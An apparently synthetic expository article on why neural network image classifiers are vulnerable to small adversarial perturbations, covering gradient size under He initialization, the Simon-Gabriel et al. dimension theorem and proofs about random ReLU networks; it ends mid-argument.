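# Input-gradient size at random initialization and the vulnerability of neural networks to small perturbations

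## Small perturbations, input gradients and random initial weights

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image stored as a list of numbers, computes a score for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. It computes the scores using layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights and adds up the products. In the networks most relevant here, it then replaces a negative sum with zero, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit). The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them until the scores fit a set of labelled examples.

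Highly accurate image classifiers often give a wrong answer after a change to the image that is too small for a person to notice but was chosen to cause an error. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. Researchers have attributed this vulnerability to the data, the training procedure and the networks themselves. The networks' role can be studied before training, because the programmer chooses the distribution of the initial weights. One can calculate from that distribution how strongly an untrained network's output responds to a small change in its input, and this response grows with the number of inputs. It is harder to determine whether this growth persists after training.

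The input x has d coordinates, and d is called the input dimension. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three numbers per pixel, so d = 3,072. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for photographs, d = 150,528. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change that alters the predicted class. Other work fixes a maximum size ε and counts any change δ no larger than ε as adversarial if it alters the class. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study random networks with a single output whose sign gives the class. They require δ to flip the sign while being much shorter than x.

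The size of δ depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 lets an attacker move every coordinate by up to 0.01. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length. These norms match human perception only roughly. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) points out that a change to one corner pixel has the same ℓ∞ norm as the same change across the whole picture.

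### The first-order rule

During training, a loss measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, converts the raw scores, or logits, f_1(x), …, f_K(x) into probabilities p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j) and equals −log p_y, where y is the correct class.

There are then two kinds of input gradient to keep apart. The gradient of a logit is the list of d derivatives of that one score with respect to the input coordinates. The loss gradient is the same list for the loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the second in terms of the first, and their formula rearranges to

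∇L = Σ_{k≠y} p_k (∇f_k − ∇f_y).

Each wrong class contributes the difference between its logit gradient and that of the correct class, in proportion to the probability it receives.

Near x the loss is approximately linear, so moving the input by δ changes the loss by about g·δ = g_1δ_1 + … + g_dδ_d, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can choose each δ_i separately, and raises the loss most by choosing +ε where g_i is positive and −ε where it is negative. Each coordinate then adds ε|g_i|, for a total of ε times the ℓ1 norm of g (the sum of its absolute values). With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best δ points along g, and the loss rises by ε times the ℓ2 norm of g. For a gradient of (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the ℓ∞ attack adds 0.7 to the loss and the ℓ2 attack adds 0.5.

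*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) states that, to first order, an attack of size ε in the ℓp norm raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient. The dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ∞ pairs with ℓ1, and ℓ2 with itself. The product of ε and the dual norm is called the first-order vulnerability at x. It is exact only in the limit of tiny ε, and for a finite ε the curvature of the loss can make the actual rise much larger or smaller. A higher loss does not always mean a wrong answer, so the paper uses "adversarial damage" for the average rise in the loss and "adversarial vulnerability" for the probability that some perturbation of size at most ε changes the class.

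### Budgets for images of different sizes

To compare a small image with a large one, one has to decide what counts as the same attack on both. The natural choice is to hold the change per pixel fixed. If all d coordinates change by ε_∞, the p-th powers of the changes sum to d·ε_∞^p, and the ℓp norm of the perturbation is

ε_p = ε_∞ d^(1/p).

An ℓ2 budget therefore has to grow as √d. A change of 0.01 per coordinate has an ℓ2 length of 0.55 at d = 3,072 and 3.9 at d = 150,528. The length of the image grows at the same rate, so the ratio of image length to perturbation length stays constant. For this reason, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues treat perturbations of these sizes as about equally visible.

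With budgets set this way, the choice of norm does not affect how fast vulnerability grows with the input dimension d. If a typical coordinate of the loss gradient has size |g|, the gradient's ℓq norm is about d^(1/q)|g|. The first-order vulnerability is then about ε_∞ d^(1/p) · d^(1/q)|g| = ε_∞ d|g|, because 1/p + 1/q = 1. For the vulnerability not to depend on image size, the gradient coordinates would have to shrink as fast as 1/d.

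### First-order distance and the scale of the weights

The loss gradient has a defect as a measure of robustness, which shows up when one asks how far an input lies from a different answer. Take a network with one output f whose sign gives the class. If f is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, the nearest point at which the sign flips lies at distance |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. For any other differentiable f, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put the gradient at x in the place of w, which gives the first-order distance

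|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖₂.

Their attack takes a step of this length, recomputes the gradient, and repeats until the class changes. With several classes, it divides the gap between the top logit and each rival logit by the ℓ2 norm of the difference between their gradients, then steps toward the rival with the smallest ratio. For an ℓ∞ attack, the ℓ1 norm replaces the ℓ2 norm.

Multiplying every weight in a ReLU network by the same positive constant c does not change the ratio of the output's size to the gradient's size if the biases are zero, as they are under He initialization. Biases are the constants that neurons add to their sums. Scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, so with L layers of weights the network's output becomes c^L f(x) and its gradient becomes c^L ∇f(x). For example, halving every weight in a ten-layer network divides both the output and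 its gradient by 1,024, and the same perturbations flip the same inputs as before.

Rescaling the logits does change the loss gradient. Shrinking them shrinks the differences between their gradients, which eventually shrinks the loss gradient too. Enlarging the logits of a correctly classified input drives p_y towards one and the probabilities of the wrong classes towards zero, so the loss gradient also vanishes. Croce and Hein demonstrated the second effect on a published classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 colour images. They attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps within the allowed budget, here 100 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. At the model's original logit scale, almost every coordinate of the gradient was zero in computer arithmetic, and the attack made no progress. Dividing the logits by constants of up to 1,000, which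 alters no decision, gave a much more accurate and lower estimate of the model's robustness. A small loss gradient is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the networks being compared have logits of similar size.

### Why initial weights shrink as fan-in grows

A deep network will not train if its initial weights are badly scaled. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) derives the right scale for ReLU networks by requiring that signals keep the same size from one layer to the next.

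Consider a neuron that receives n inputs; n is its fan-in. If its weights are independent with mean zero, the variance of its sum is n · Var(w) · E[x²], where x stands for a typical input to the neuron. Those inputs come out of ReLUs in the layer below. The sums in that layer spread symmetrically around zero, and ReLU removes the negative half of them, and with it half of the mean square. So E[x²] is half the variance of the sums below, and each layer multiplies the variance by ½ · n · Var(w). Over many layers these factors multiply, and any value other than one makes the signal explode or die away exponentially. Setting the factor to one gives

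Var(w) = 2/n,

the rule now called He initialization. For neurons without ReLU the ½ drops out and the answer is Var(w) = 1/n. This is LeCun initialization, named after the first author of Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), *Efficient Backprop*. Gradients travelling backwards through the layers obey nearly the same condition.

Initial weights of the wrong scale can stop a deep network from learning. For a known image network with ten convolutional layers, He and colleagues calculated that giving every weight a standard deviation of 0.01, once a common default, makes the gradient that reaches the second layer about 17,000 times smaller than it would be under their own rule. The factor of two between the rules also matters in very deep networks. A 30-layer ReLU network learned with variance 2/fan-in but stalled completely with 1/fan-in, although a 22-layer network trained with either. Starting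 with tiny weights is therefore not a practical way to give a deep network tiny gradients, and the rescaling argument implies that it would not move the decision boundary anyway.

Both rules make a typical weight proportional to 1/√n. Weights therefore shrink as a neuron's number of inputs grows, but more slowly than the 1/d that constant vulnerability would require.

### One neuron with d inputs

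The consequence is easiest to see in a network with a single neuron and no ReLU, an example that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use to motivate their theorems. The neuron receives all d input coordinates, each with mean zero and variance one, and its weights come from a normal distribution with the LeCun variance 1/d. The output w·x then has variance d · (1/d) · 1 = 1 for any image size, and its gradient with respect to the input is the weight vector w.

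An ℓ∞ attack of size ε shifts the output by ε times the ℓ1 norm of w. The mean absolute value of a normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, which is 1/√d for each weight. Each weight therefore adds √(2/(πd)) to the norm on average, and all d weights add √(2d/π). For ε = 0.01, the average shift is 0.01·√(2d/π).

If random noise instead moves each coordinate by +0.01 or −0.01, independently and with equal probability, the contributions mostly cancel, and the shift has a standard deviation of 0.01 times the ℓ2 norm of w. That norm is close to one for every d.

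| Input | d | Shift from an ℓ∞ attack of 0.01 | Outputs whose sign the attack can flip | Typical shift from random ±0.01 noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.22 | 18% | 0.01 |
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.44 | 34% | 0.01 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 3.1 | 99.8% | 0.01 |

The noise flips about 0.3% of outputs at every size. Steps are measured in standard deviations of a pixel value. In the image sets of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, one standard deviation is about a fifth of the full pixel range, so a step of 0.01 is roughly half the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record.

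The ℓ2 distance from the input to the nearest point where the output changes sign is |w·x| / ‖w‖₂, which is typically around 1 for any d. The input has length √d, about 55 for the small colour image and 388 for the large one. The budget of 0.01 per coordinate has an ℓ2 length of 0.55 for the small image, which is below the typical distance, and 3.9 for the large one, which is well above it. With He initialization, the output and the shift would both be √2 times larger, so the percentages in the table would not change.

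Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove that for linear classifiers in general, a step in a random direction must be of the order of √d times as long as the best-chosen step to change the label. If an attacker can choose the best step only within a random subspace of dimension m, the factor is √(d/m), which is about 10 when m is 1% of d. Their results extend to nonlinear classifiers as long as the decision boundary does not curve too sharply. Robustness to random noise is therefore poor evidence of robustness to attack, and it becomes weaker evidence as the input dimension grows.

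Measurements on trained networks also show a decline. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the smallest label-changing perturbation as a fraction of the image's length. For two networks on MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 handwritten digits, the fraction was 0.11 to 0.20. It was 0.023 to 0.030 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.002 to 0.003 on the large photographs of ImageNet. For the single neuron, the fraction is around 1/√d, which gives 0.036, 0.018 and 0.0026 for the three datasets. The last two values are close to the measurements, but this is weak evidence because the datasets also differ in difficulty and number of classes, and the MNIST value is too low by a factor of three or more.

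### The linear explanation and its correction

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that ordinary linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples. Researchers had earlier speculated that the cause was the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and his coauthors argued that if w has n entries of average magnitude m, an ℓ∞ attack of size ε can change the sum w·x by εmn. The limit on each coordinate's change stays fixed as n grows, so many changes too small to notice add up to a large one. They suggested that ReLU networks, which designers keep close to linear to make them easier to train, would be vulnerable to the same attack. This led to the fast gradient sign method, which sets δ to ε times the sign of the loss gradient and is the best ℓ∞ attack under the first-order rule.

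With pixel values between 0 and 1, the method at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a linear classifier from 1.6% to 99% on the task of telling handwritten 3s from 7s. A perturbation of 0.007 per coordinate changed how GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet classifier, labeled a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues also explained that training on random noise gives little protection because the expected dot product of zero-mean noise with any fixed weight vector is zero.

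εmn grows in proportion to n only if the average weight magnitude m stays the same as inputs are added. Under the initialization rules, m falls as 1/√n, so εmn is proportional to ε√n. Going from 3,072 inputs to 150,528 therefore multiplies the effect of the perturbation by 7 rather than 49. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues made this correction and proved the same √n growth for whole ReLU networks at initialization, almost regardless of architecture.

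Tanay and Griffin had raised a different objection, that the original argument ignores the size of w·x. If the unperturbed sum also grows in proportion to n, the relative effect of the attack does not change with n. They tested this by enlarging the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and training a linear classifier on each version. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The change per pixel was nearly the same, so the larger images were no easier to attack.

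This does not contradict the one-neuron calculation, which uses random weights rather than trained ones. The trained weight vector resembled the average 3 minus the average 7. It lines up with the digits, so the terms of w·x reinforce one another and their sum grows as fast as the effect of the attack. Random weights are unrelated to the image, so the terms of w·x largely cancel. The attacker's terms do not, because he picks their signs, and this difference produces the √d. The objection does refute the claim that high dimension alone makes any linear classifier fragile. Tanay and Griffin also give an artificial case in which a linear classifier on 100 by 100 images has no adversarial examples. The classes differ in whether the right half of the image is black or white, so only a visible change to that half can alter the answer.

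Some evidence from trained deep networks also counts against the linear picture. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted how many of them lie on the line from an image to its adversarial version. The path crossed many pieces, and more in the gradient-sign direction than in random directions, which the paper takes to falsify the linear explanation. That conclusion seems too strong, because a path can cross many pieces whose slopes hardly differ, and the first-order rule needs only that the slope stay roughly constant over the length of the perturbation. For fully connected networks with random weights, *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) supports the linear picture by proving that a gradient-based attack of this type finds adversarial examples.

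## The 2019 theorem that input dimension, not architecture, sets gradient size

The input gradient of a single linear neuron is its weight vector. In a deep network, the input gradient of a logit combines the weights of every layer. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that for a large class of ReLU networks with He initialization, the average size of this gradient over the random weights depends only on the input dimension d, and not on the number of layers, their widths or how they connect.

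The average gradient size is also the same for a photograph and for static. Earlier explanations of why high input dimension makes classifiers vulnerable, by contrast, relied on assumptions about the data. Gilmer and colleagues and Shafahi and colleagues assumed, for example, that the data lie on concentric spheres or have a bounded density that is positive everywhere. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that images do not fit such assumptions. They argue that neighbouring pixels become more alike as the resolution rises, so sharper images should be easier to classify. They therefore look for the cause of the vulnerability in the classifier.

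### What the theorems state

Theorem 4 concerns fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives the outputs of all the neurons in the layer below. Each coordinate of a logit gradient then has a typical size proportional to 1/√d. The same holds for the loss gradient, and since the ℓq norm of d coordinates of equal size is d^(1/q) times that size,

‖∇L‖_q ∝ d^(1/q − 1/2).

Whether the gradient grows with d therefore depends on the norm. The ℓ2 norm of a logit gradient is the same for every d, while its ℓ1 norm grows as √d. But at a fixed change per pixel, first-order damage grows as √d for every attack norm, because the budget grows faster for attack norms where the gradient grows more slowly.

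| Attack norm | Matching norm of the loss gradient | Growth of that norm | Growth of the budget at a fixed change per pixel | Growth of first-order damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | √d | none | √d |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | none | √d | √d |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | 1/√d | d | √d |

The last row is more formal than practical. An ℓ1 attacker gains most by putting the whole perturbation on the coordinate with the largest derivative. At 0.01 per coordinate and d = 3,072, that means changing a single pixel value by 31 standard deviations, although the full pixel range is only about five. The linear approximation is of little use for a step that large.

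Theorem 5 covers any feedforward network (one whose connections form no loops) with linear connections and ReLUs. For all such networks, the ℓ2 norm of a logit gradient does not depend on d, and the damage from an ℓ2 attack grows as √d. If the connections also satisfy a symmetry condition, the formula for every ℓq norm holds.

Corollary 6 applies this to convolutional networks, the usual image classifiers, in which each neuron takes input from a small patch of the image and neurons at different positions share their weights. It covers any sequence of convolutional and fully connected layers, including strided convolutions, which skip positions to shrink the image. It does not cover average pooling or residual connections, because their fixed weights do not follow He initialization.

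The theorems are phrased in terms of vulnerability, but they establish only that the gradient, and hence first-order damage, grows. They do not establish how often the predicted class changes.

### The assumptions

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues number their assumptions H1 to H5:

- H1: a ReLU follows every neuron except the inputs, and it lets the signal through half of the time, whatever the weights are.
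- H2: the neurons form layers, and no path through the network visits the same layer twice.
- H3: every weight has mean zero and variance 2/fan-in.
- H4: weights in different layers are independent.
- H5: the product of two different weights leaving the same neuron averages zero.

He initialization guarantees H3 to H5. The weights need not come from a normal distribution, and H5 allows the weight sharing in convolutional networks. H1 is an approximation taken from earlier work by Balduzzi and colleagues. Training breaks the assumptions about the weights, so the paper presents its theorems as order-of-magnitude estimates at initialization and studies trained networks experimentally.

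The symmetry condition, S, requires roughly that no pixel be better connected than any other. Each path from an input coordinate to the output has a list of the fan-ins of the neurons along it, and S requires the collection of these lists to be the same for every input coordinate. Fully connected networks satisfy S exactly, and convolutional networks nearly do, since only pixels near the edge fall into fewer patches. Wrapping or mirroring the image at its borders reduces this discrepancy.

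### A network with four inputs

A small example contains most of the proof. Take four inputs, three hidden neurons with ReLUs and one linear output f. Hidden neuron j gives input i the weight w_ji, and the output gives hidden neuron j the weight v_j. The chain rule gives

∂f/∂x_i = v_1 w_1i σ_1 + v_2 w_2i σ_2 + v_3 w_3i σ_3,

where σ_j is 1 if hidden neuron j is active and 0 if its ReLU blocks the signal. The three terms correspond to the three paths from input i to the output.

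Squaring the sum produces three squares and some cross terms, such as 2 v_1 v_2 w_1i w_2i σ_1 σ_2. The output weights v_1 and v_2 are independent with mean zero, and nothing else in this term depends on them, so it averages zero. The other cross terms vanish for the same reason. In each remaining square, the hidden weight has variance 2/4, the output weight has variance 2/3, and the neuron is active half of the time. The average over the random weights is therefore

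E[(∂f/∂x_i)²] = 3 · (2/4) · (2/3) · (1/2) = 1/2.

LeCun initialization halves the variance in both layers, which gives 3 · (1/4) · (1/3) · (1/2) = 1/8.

Doubling the number of hidden neurons to six doubles the number of paths and halves the variance of the output weights, so the He average stays at 1/2. Doubling the number of inputs to eight halves the average to 1/4 but doubles the number of coordinates, so the squared ℓ2 norm of the gradient averages 2 in every case. The ℓ1 norm grows with the number of inputs. If each coordinate had exactly its root-mean-square size, the ℓ1 norm would be 2.8 with four inputs and 4 with eight, a ratio of √2.

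For this network, the paper's formula gives 1/d = 1/4 instead of 1/2, because H1 puts a ReLU on every non-input neuron, including the output, and the output ReLU contributes another factor of 1/2. Classifiers normally don't apply a ReLU to their logits, so 2/d is the right value for them. This constant factor does not affect how the gradient scales with d.

### Counting paths through many layers

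In a deeper network, the derivative of logit f_k with respect to input x_i is again a sum over paths. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all its ReLUs are active and zero otherwise.

Suppose that the hidden layers have widths n_1, n_2, …, n_m. There are n_1 · n_2 ⋯ n_m paths from one input coordinate to one logit. The weights along a path have variances 2/d, 2/n_1, …, 2/n_m, and under H1 each comes with a ReLU that is active half of the time. The factors of 2 and 1/2 cancel, leaving

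E[(∂f_k/∂x_i)²] = (n_1 n_2 ⋯ n_m) · (1/d) · (1/n_1) · (1/n_2) ⋯ (1/n_m) = 1/d.

An extra layer of 1,000 neurons multiplies the number of paths by 1,000 and divides the mean square of each path's contribution by 1,000, so these effects cancel. The factor 1/d remains because all the paths start at one input coordinate, so their number has no factor of d to cancel it. LeCun initialization lacks the factors of 2, so each additional hidden layer halves the result.

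This calculation also relies on the cross terms vanishing. Two different paths from the same input must split at some neuron, leaving it through different weights. The product of these weights averages zero by H5, and H4 allows this average to be taken separately from the weights in other layers. Without this cancellation, different paths could reinforce one another and the widths would no longer drop out of the result.

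### A random walk from the output to the inputs

Fan-ins and path counts can vary from neuron to neuron in a general feedforward network, so one cannot just multiply the widths. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues replace the count with a random walk. The walk starts at the output and, at each step, moves to a neuron chosen uniformly at random from those that feed the current one, until it reaches an input.

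The probability that the walk takes a given path is the product of 1/fan-in over the neurons it leaves. Under H1 and H3, the path's mean squared contribution to the gradient is the product of (2/fan-in) · (1/2) over the same neurons, which equals that probability. The mean squared derivative with respect to an input coordinate is therefore the probability that the walk ends there. The walk must end at some coordinate, so these probabilities sum to one, and the squared ℓ2 norm of a logit gradient averages one for any such network. Condition S makes every endpoint equally likely, so each coordinate's mean squared derivative is 1/d.

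The lemma resolves an apparent difficulty with convolutional networks. A neuron that looks at a 3 by 3 patch of a colour image has a fan-in of 27, however large the image is, so the first-layer weights do not shrink as the image grows. Consider 64 kernels of this size, applied at every position of an h by h colour image that wraps around at its edges, followed by ReLUs and one linear output connected to everything. The output has a fan-in of 64h². Each input coordinate reaches it by 9 · 64 = 576 paths, and the mean squared derivative is

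576 · (2/27) · (2/(64h²)) · (1/2) = 2/(3h²) = 2/d.

The output layer supplies the dependence on image size that the first layer lacks.

Strided layers satisfy S exactly if their patches cover all pixels equally often. The paper states that a layer size divisible by the stride is enough, but 3 by 3 patches that move two pixels at a time cover every second column twice and the others once, and the same goes for the rows. The walk then reaches some pixels four times as often as others. This does not change the average squared ℓ2 norm, and in one such layer it lowers the ℓ1 norm by only about 3%, at any image size.

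### From the logits to the loss

In the cross-entropy loss gradient, the logit gradient of each wrong class k has weight p_k, and that of the correct class y has weight −(1 − p_y). The logit gradients of different classes are uncorrelated, because the paths to different logits end in different weights. Each coordinate of the loss gradient therefore has a mean square of about

((1 − p_y)² + Σ_{k≠y} p_k²) / d.

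With ten equally probable classes, the numerator is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9, so a typical coordinate of the loss gradient is almost as large as one of a logit gradient. The numerator always lies between 0 and 2 and does not contain d, so the loss gradient also scales as 1/√d as long as the probabilities do not change systematically with image size. He initialization ensures this at the start of training, because it gives the logits the same typical size for every d if the pixel values keep the same variance.

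This step is less rigorous than the path count because it treats the probabilities as fixed, although the same random weights produce both the probabilities and the gradients. The paper calls the result approximate. One line in the appendix also misprints the ℓq norm of the logit gradient as proportional to d^(1/2 − 1/q), which would make the ℓ1 norm shrink as the image grows. The exponent should be 1/q − 1/2, as in the theorem.

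Simon-Gabriel and colleagues consider reducing ordinary classification error a valid strategy against adversarial examples, because in their formula the size of the loss gradient depends on the total probability of the wrong classes. This inference needs some care, since merely enlarging the logits of correctly classified images also lowers that probability.

### Does ReLU activity depend on the weights?

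Taken literally, H1 is false. A hidden neuron in the first layer is active when w·x is positive. If all the input coordinates are positive, neurons with mostly positive weights are more likely to be active, so the weights that remain in the gradient are positive on average. If the network has a single input and it is positive, a neuron is active only when its weight is positive.

However, the mean square can be derived from a weaker assumption than H1. Reversing the signs of all the weights coming into a neuron switches an active neuron off or an inactive one on, but leaves every squared weight unchanged. If the weights are distributed symmetrically, the reversed weights are as likely as the originals. Each squared weight therefore contributes, on average, exactly half the weight's variance once the ReLU has removed the inactive cases.

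Nguyen (2021) used this symmetry in *A Fully Rigorous Proof of the Derivation of Xavier and He's Initialization* to calculate the exact mean square of the output's derivatives with respect to hidden neurons, without assuming that ReLU activity is independent of the weights. The values 1/2 and 1/8 in the four-input network are exact by the same argument. The argument also works for convolutional layers if the last layer is fully connected, because one can reverse a whole kernel at once.

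For fully connected networks, H1 gives the correct distribution of the gradient, not just the correct mean square, even though it misdescribes how individual neurons behave. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves that, for a fixed non-zero input and weights drawn independently from a symmetric distribution, replacing the on-off state of every ReLU with an independent fair coin flip leaves the distribution of the gradient unchanged. *Spurious Local Minima of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2018) had already proved, for one initialization scheme, that whether a path is active is independent of the weights along it, and that each additional hidden layer halves the probability that it is active.

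The equivalence needs a convention for neurons whose input is exactly zero, which happens when every neuron in the layer below is off. Bartlett and colleagues use a coin flip to decide whether such a neuron counts as on or off. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓp-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, extend the result to networks with symmetric random biases and bound the probability that the convention ever matters. For ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, the bound is about 10⁻²⁹.

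The assumption fails for pairs of inputs. According to *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021), Balduzzi and colleagues assumed that exactly half of the ReLUs are active for a typical input, and that exactly a quarter are active for both of two different inputs. The first assumption is correct on average, by symmetry, but the second is not correct in general. Two nearly identical images activate nearly the same neurons, so almost half of the neurons are active for both. The 2019 theorems involve one input at a time and need only the first assumption. The overlap in active neurons matters for how much the gradient changes between an image and its perturbed version.

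### One input, averaged over the weights

The path count gives the squared derivative at one fixed input, averaged over many draws of the weights. A few extreme draws can dominate this average and make it misleading, and other inputs may be more sensitive than the fixed one.

Hanin (2018), in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, shows that extreme draws of the weights can be a serious problem in deep, narrow networks. For fully connected ReLU networks with He-scaled weights, the mean squared derivative does not depend on depth, but the variance of the squared derivatives grows exponentially with the sum of 1/width over the hidden layers. Architecture therefore still affects the spread of gradient sizes, even though it does not affect the average. If a thousand hidden neurons are arranged in ten layers of 100, the sum is 0.1, and most draws have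 gradients not far from the average. If they are arranged in 100 layers of ten, the sum is 10, rare draws with enormous gradients supply most of the average, and a typical gradient is far smaller.

Dirksen and colleagues prove that in wide networks the norm of the gradient at a fixed input, and not only its average, lies within constant factors of the predicted value with high probability. That probability approaches one exponentially fast as the input dimension and the width grow. The width has to exceed a constant times L² ln(eL), where L is the number of hidden layers.

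Their first-layer weights do not shrink as d grows, so for q between 1 and 2 the ℓq norm grows as d^(1/q). *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023), which uses the same scaling, states that multiplying such bounds by 1/√d gives the values for the usual He initialization. The result is d^(1/q − 1/2), the same exponent as in Theorem 4. For larger q an additional factor appears, reaching √(ln d) for the ℓ∞ norm because the largest of many random derivatives exceeds a typical one. The damage from an ℓ1 attack therefore grows as √(d ln d), slightly faster than in the theorem.

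Dirksen and colleagues also compare a fixed input with the most sensitive input, for networks without biases. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, the gradient norm at the most sensitive input is larger only by a factor of about √(ln(eL)), up to constants, which is 1.8 for ten hidden layers. Almost any input is therefore about as sensitive as the worst one. For ℓ1 attacks, the gap is much wider and grows with d. However, the proof of the upper bound requires more than 300 million neurons per layer for 32 by 32 colour images and ten hidden layers, so the comparison is only suggestive for networks of realistic size.

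### Why smaller weights are no cure

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue against remedying the problem by making the initial weights small enough that the gradient coordinates shrink as fast as 1/d. Citing He and colleagues, they say this would make the output signal vanish and deep networks impossible to train. They add that multiplying all the weights by a constant does not change the network's decisions.

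The argument about training seems weaker than it sounds. A ten-layer network can cancel the sevenfold growth between 3,072 and 150,528 inputs with weights only 18% smaller in each layer. Kaiming He and colleagues say that a constant factor in a single layer does not matter, and their 22-layer network still trained when LeCun variances made the signal about 2,000 times smaller.

The argument about decisions is stronger, because the output shrinks along with the gradient. It also holds if one rescales each layer by a different constant. Bartlett and colleagues note that, in their random networks, the scale of the weights in any layer does not affect how large a perturbation must be, relative to the input, to change the sign of the output.

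## Proofs that a small gradient step flips a random network's output

The theorems on gradient size describe a network's slope at one point. A steep slope there does not guarantee that a small step changes the decision, because the slope can change along the way. For example, the function f(t) = 1 + 0.01 sin(1000t) has value 1 and slope 10 at t = 0, so its first-order distance to a sign change is 0.1. But the sine term changes the function's value by at most 0.01, so the function never falls below 0.99.

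A ReLU network might have ripples too, since its gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. Bartlett and colleagues give a simple condition that excludes them. For a step δ, the linear approximation differs from the true output by at most

‖δ‖₂ · (the largest change in the gradient within a distance ‖δ‖₂ of x).

For instance, if the gradient changes by no more than a tenth of its length during the step, a step 12% longer than the first-order distance always flips the output's sign.

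Since 2020, several papers have proved that random networks satisfy such a condition over the relevant distance, or have shown by other means that a nearby input flips the output. They consider networks with a single output, but the results also apply to the comparison of any two classes, because the difference between two logits is an output of the same kind.

### The exact first-order distance

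For ReLU networks without biases, one can calculate how far the linear approximation says to move. Multiplying the input by a positive factor switches no neuron and multiplies the output by the same factor, so f(x) = ∇f(x)·x. If u is the unit vector in the direction of the gradient, then

|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖₂ = |u·x|.

The length of the gradient cancels, and only its direction matters.

The distribution of that direction follows from Lemma 2.1 of Bartlett and colleagues, which lets one replace the on-off states of the ReLUs with fair coin flips. The proof relies on the same symmetry as Nguyen's calculation. Multiplying all the weights into a neuron by the same random sign turns the neuron on or off with equal probability, and the outgoing weights, which are also symmetric, absorb the sign. Repeating this layer by layer makes every on-off state independent of all the weights.

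The formula for the gradient then no longer contains the input x. If the first-layer weights are normally distributed, rotating them all together does not change their distribution, so the gradient's direction u is uniform on the unit sphere. It follows that u·x has mean zero and a standard deviation of exactly ‖x‖₂/√d. For large d, its distribution is very close to normal.

This result does not depend on the network's widths, depth or weight scale. It requires only normally distributed weights in the first layer, symmetrically distributed weights in the other layers, no biases and a nonzero gradient. For a fixed input, the first-order distance of any such network has the same distribution as that of a single linear neuron. This is consistent with Hanin's result that gradient sizes vary enormously in deep, narrow networks, because the output varies in the same proportion as the gradient.

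With pixel values of variance one, this distance is around 1 at any image size, while the length of the input is about 55 at d = 3,072. The table shows how often, under the linear approximation, a step of a given length along the gradient flips the sign.

| Step length | Signs flipped | Step as a share of ‖x‖₂, d = 3,072 | Step as a share of ‖x‖₂, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.9% | 0.13% |
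| 1 | 68% | 1.8% | 0.26% |
| 2 | 95% | 3.6% | 0.52% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 5.4% | 0.77% |

At d = 3,072, a step of length 1 changes a typical coordinate by 0.018 standard deviations, which is about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can represent. The ℓ∞ percentages for the single neuron also hold to first order for random ReLU networks of any depth.

### Shrinking layers and gradient flow

The remaining question is whether the gradient stays useful over a distance of about ‖x‖₂/√d. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ^2 Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that it does for certain fully connected networks of fixed depth. As d grows, the width of each layer must become a vanishing fraction of the width of the layer before it, while even the last hidden layer keeps growing. Their result uses gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with ever smaller steps, which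 follows the current gradient at every point of its path. For any fixed non-zero input, gradient flow flips the output's sign with a probability that approaches one, after a path of length ‖x‖₂/√d up to logarithmic factors.

The proof shows that the gradient cannot become too short along the way. The gradient is a product of the weight matrices, with the columns of inactive neurons set to zero. When layers shrink, each matrix has many more columns than rows. A random matrix of this shape maps the unit ball onto a set that contains a smaller ball of some fixed radius c, even after one deletes a large fraction of its columns. A product of t such matrices maps the unit ball onto a set that contains a ball of radius c^t. Since the network has a single output, its gradient therefore has a length of at least c^t.

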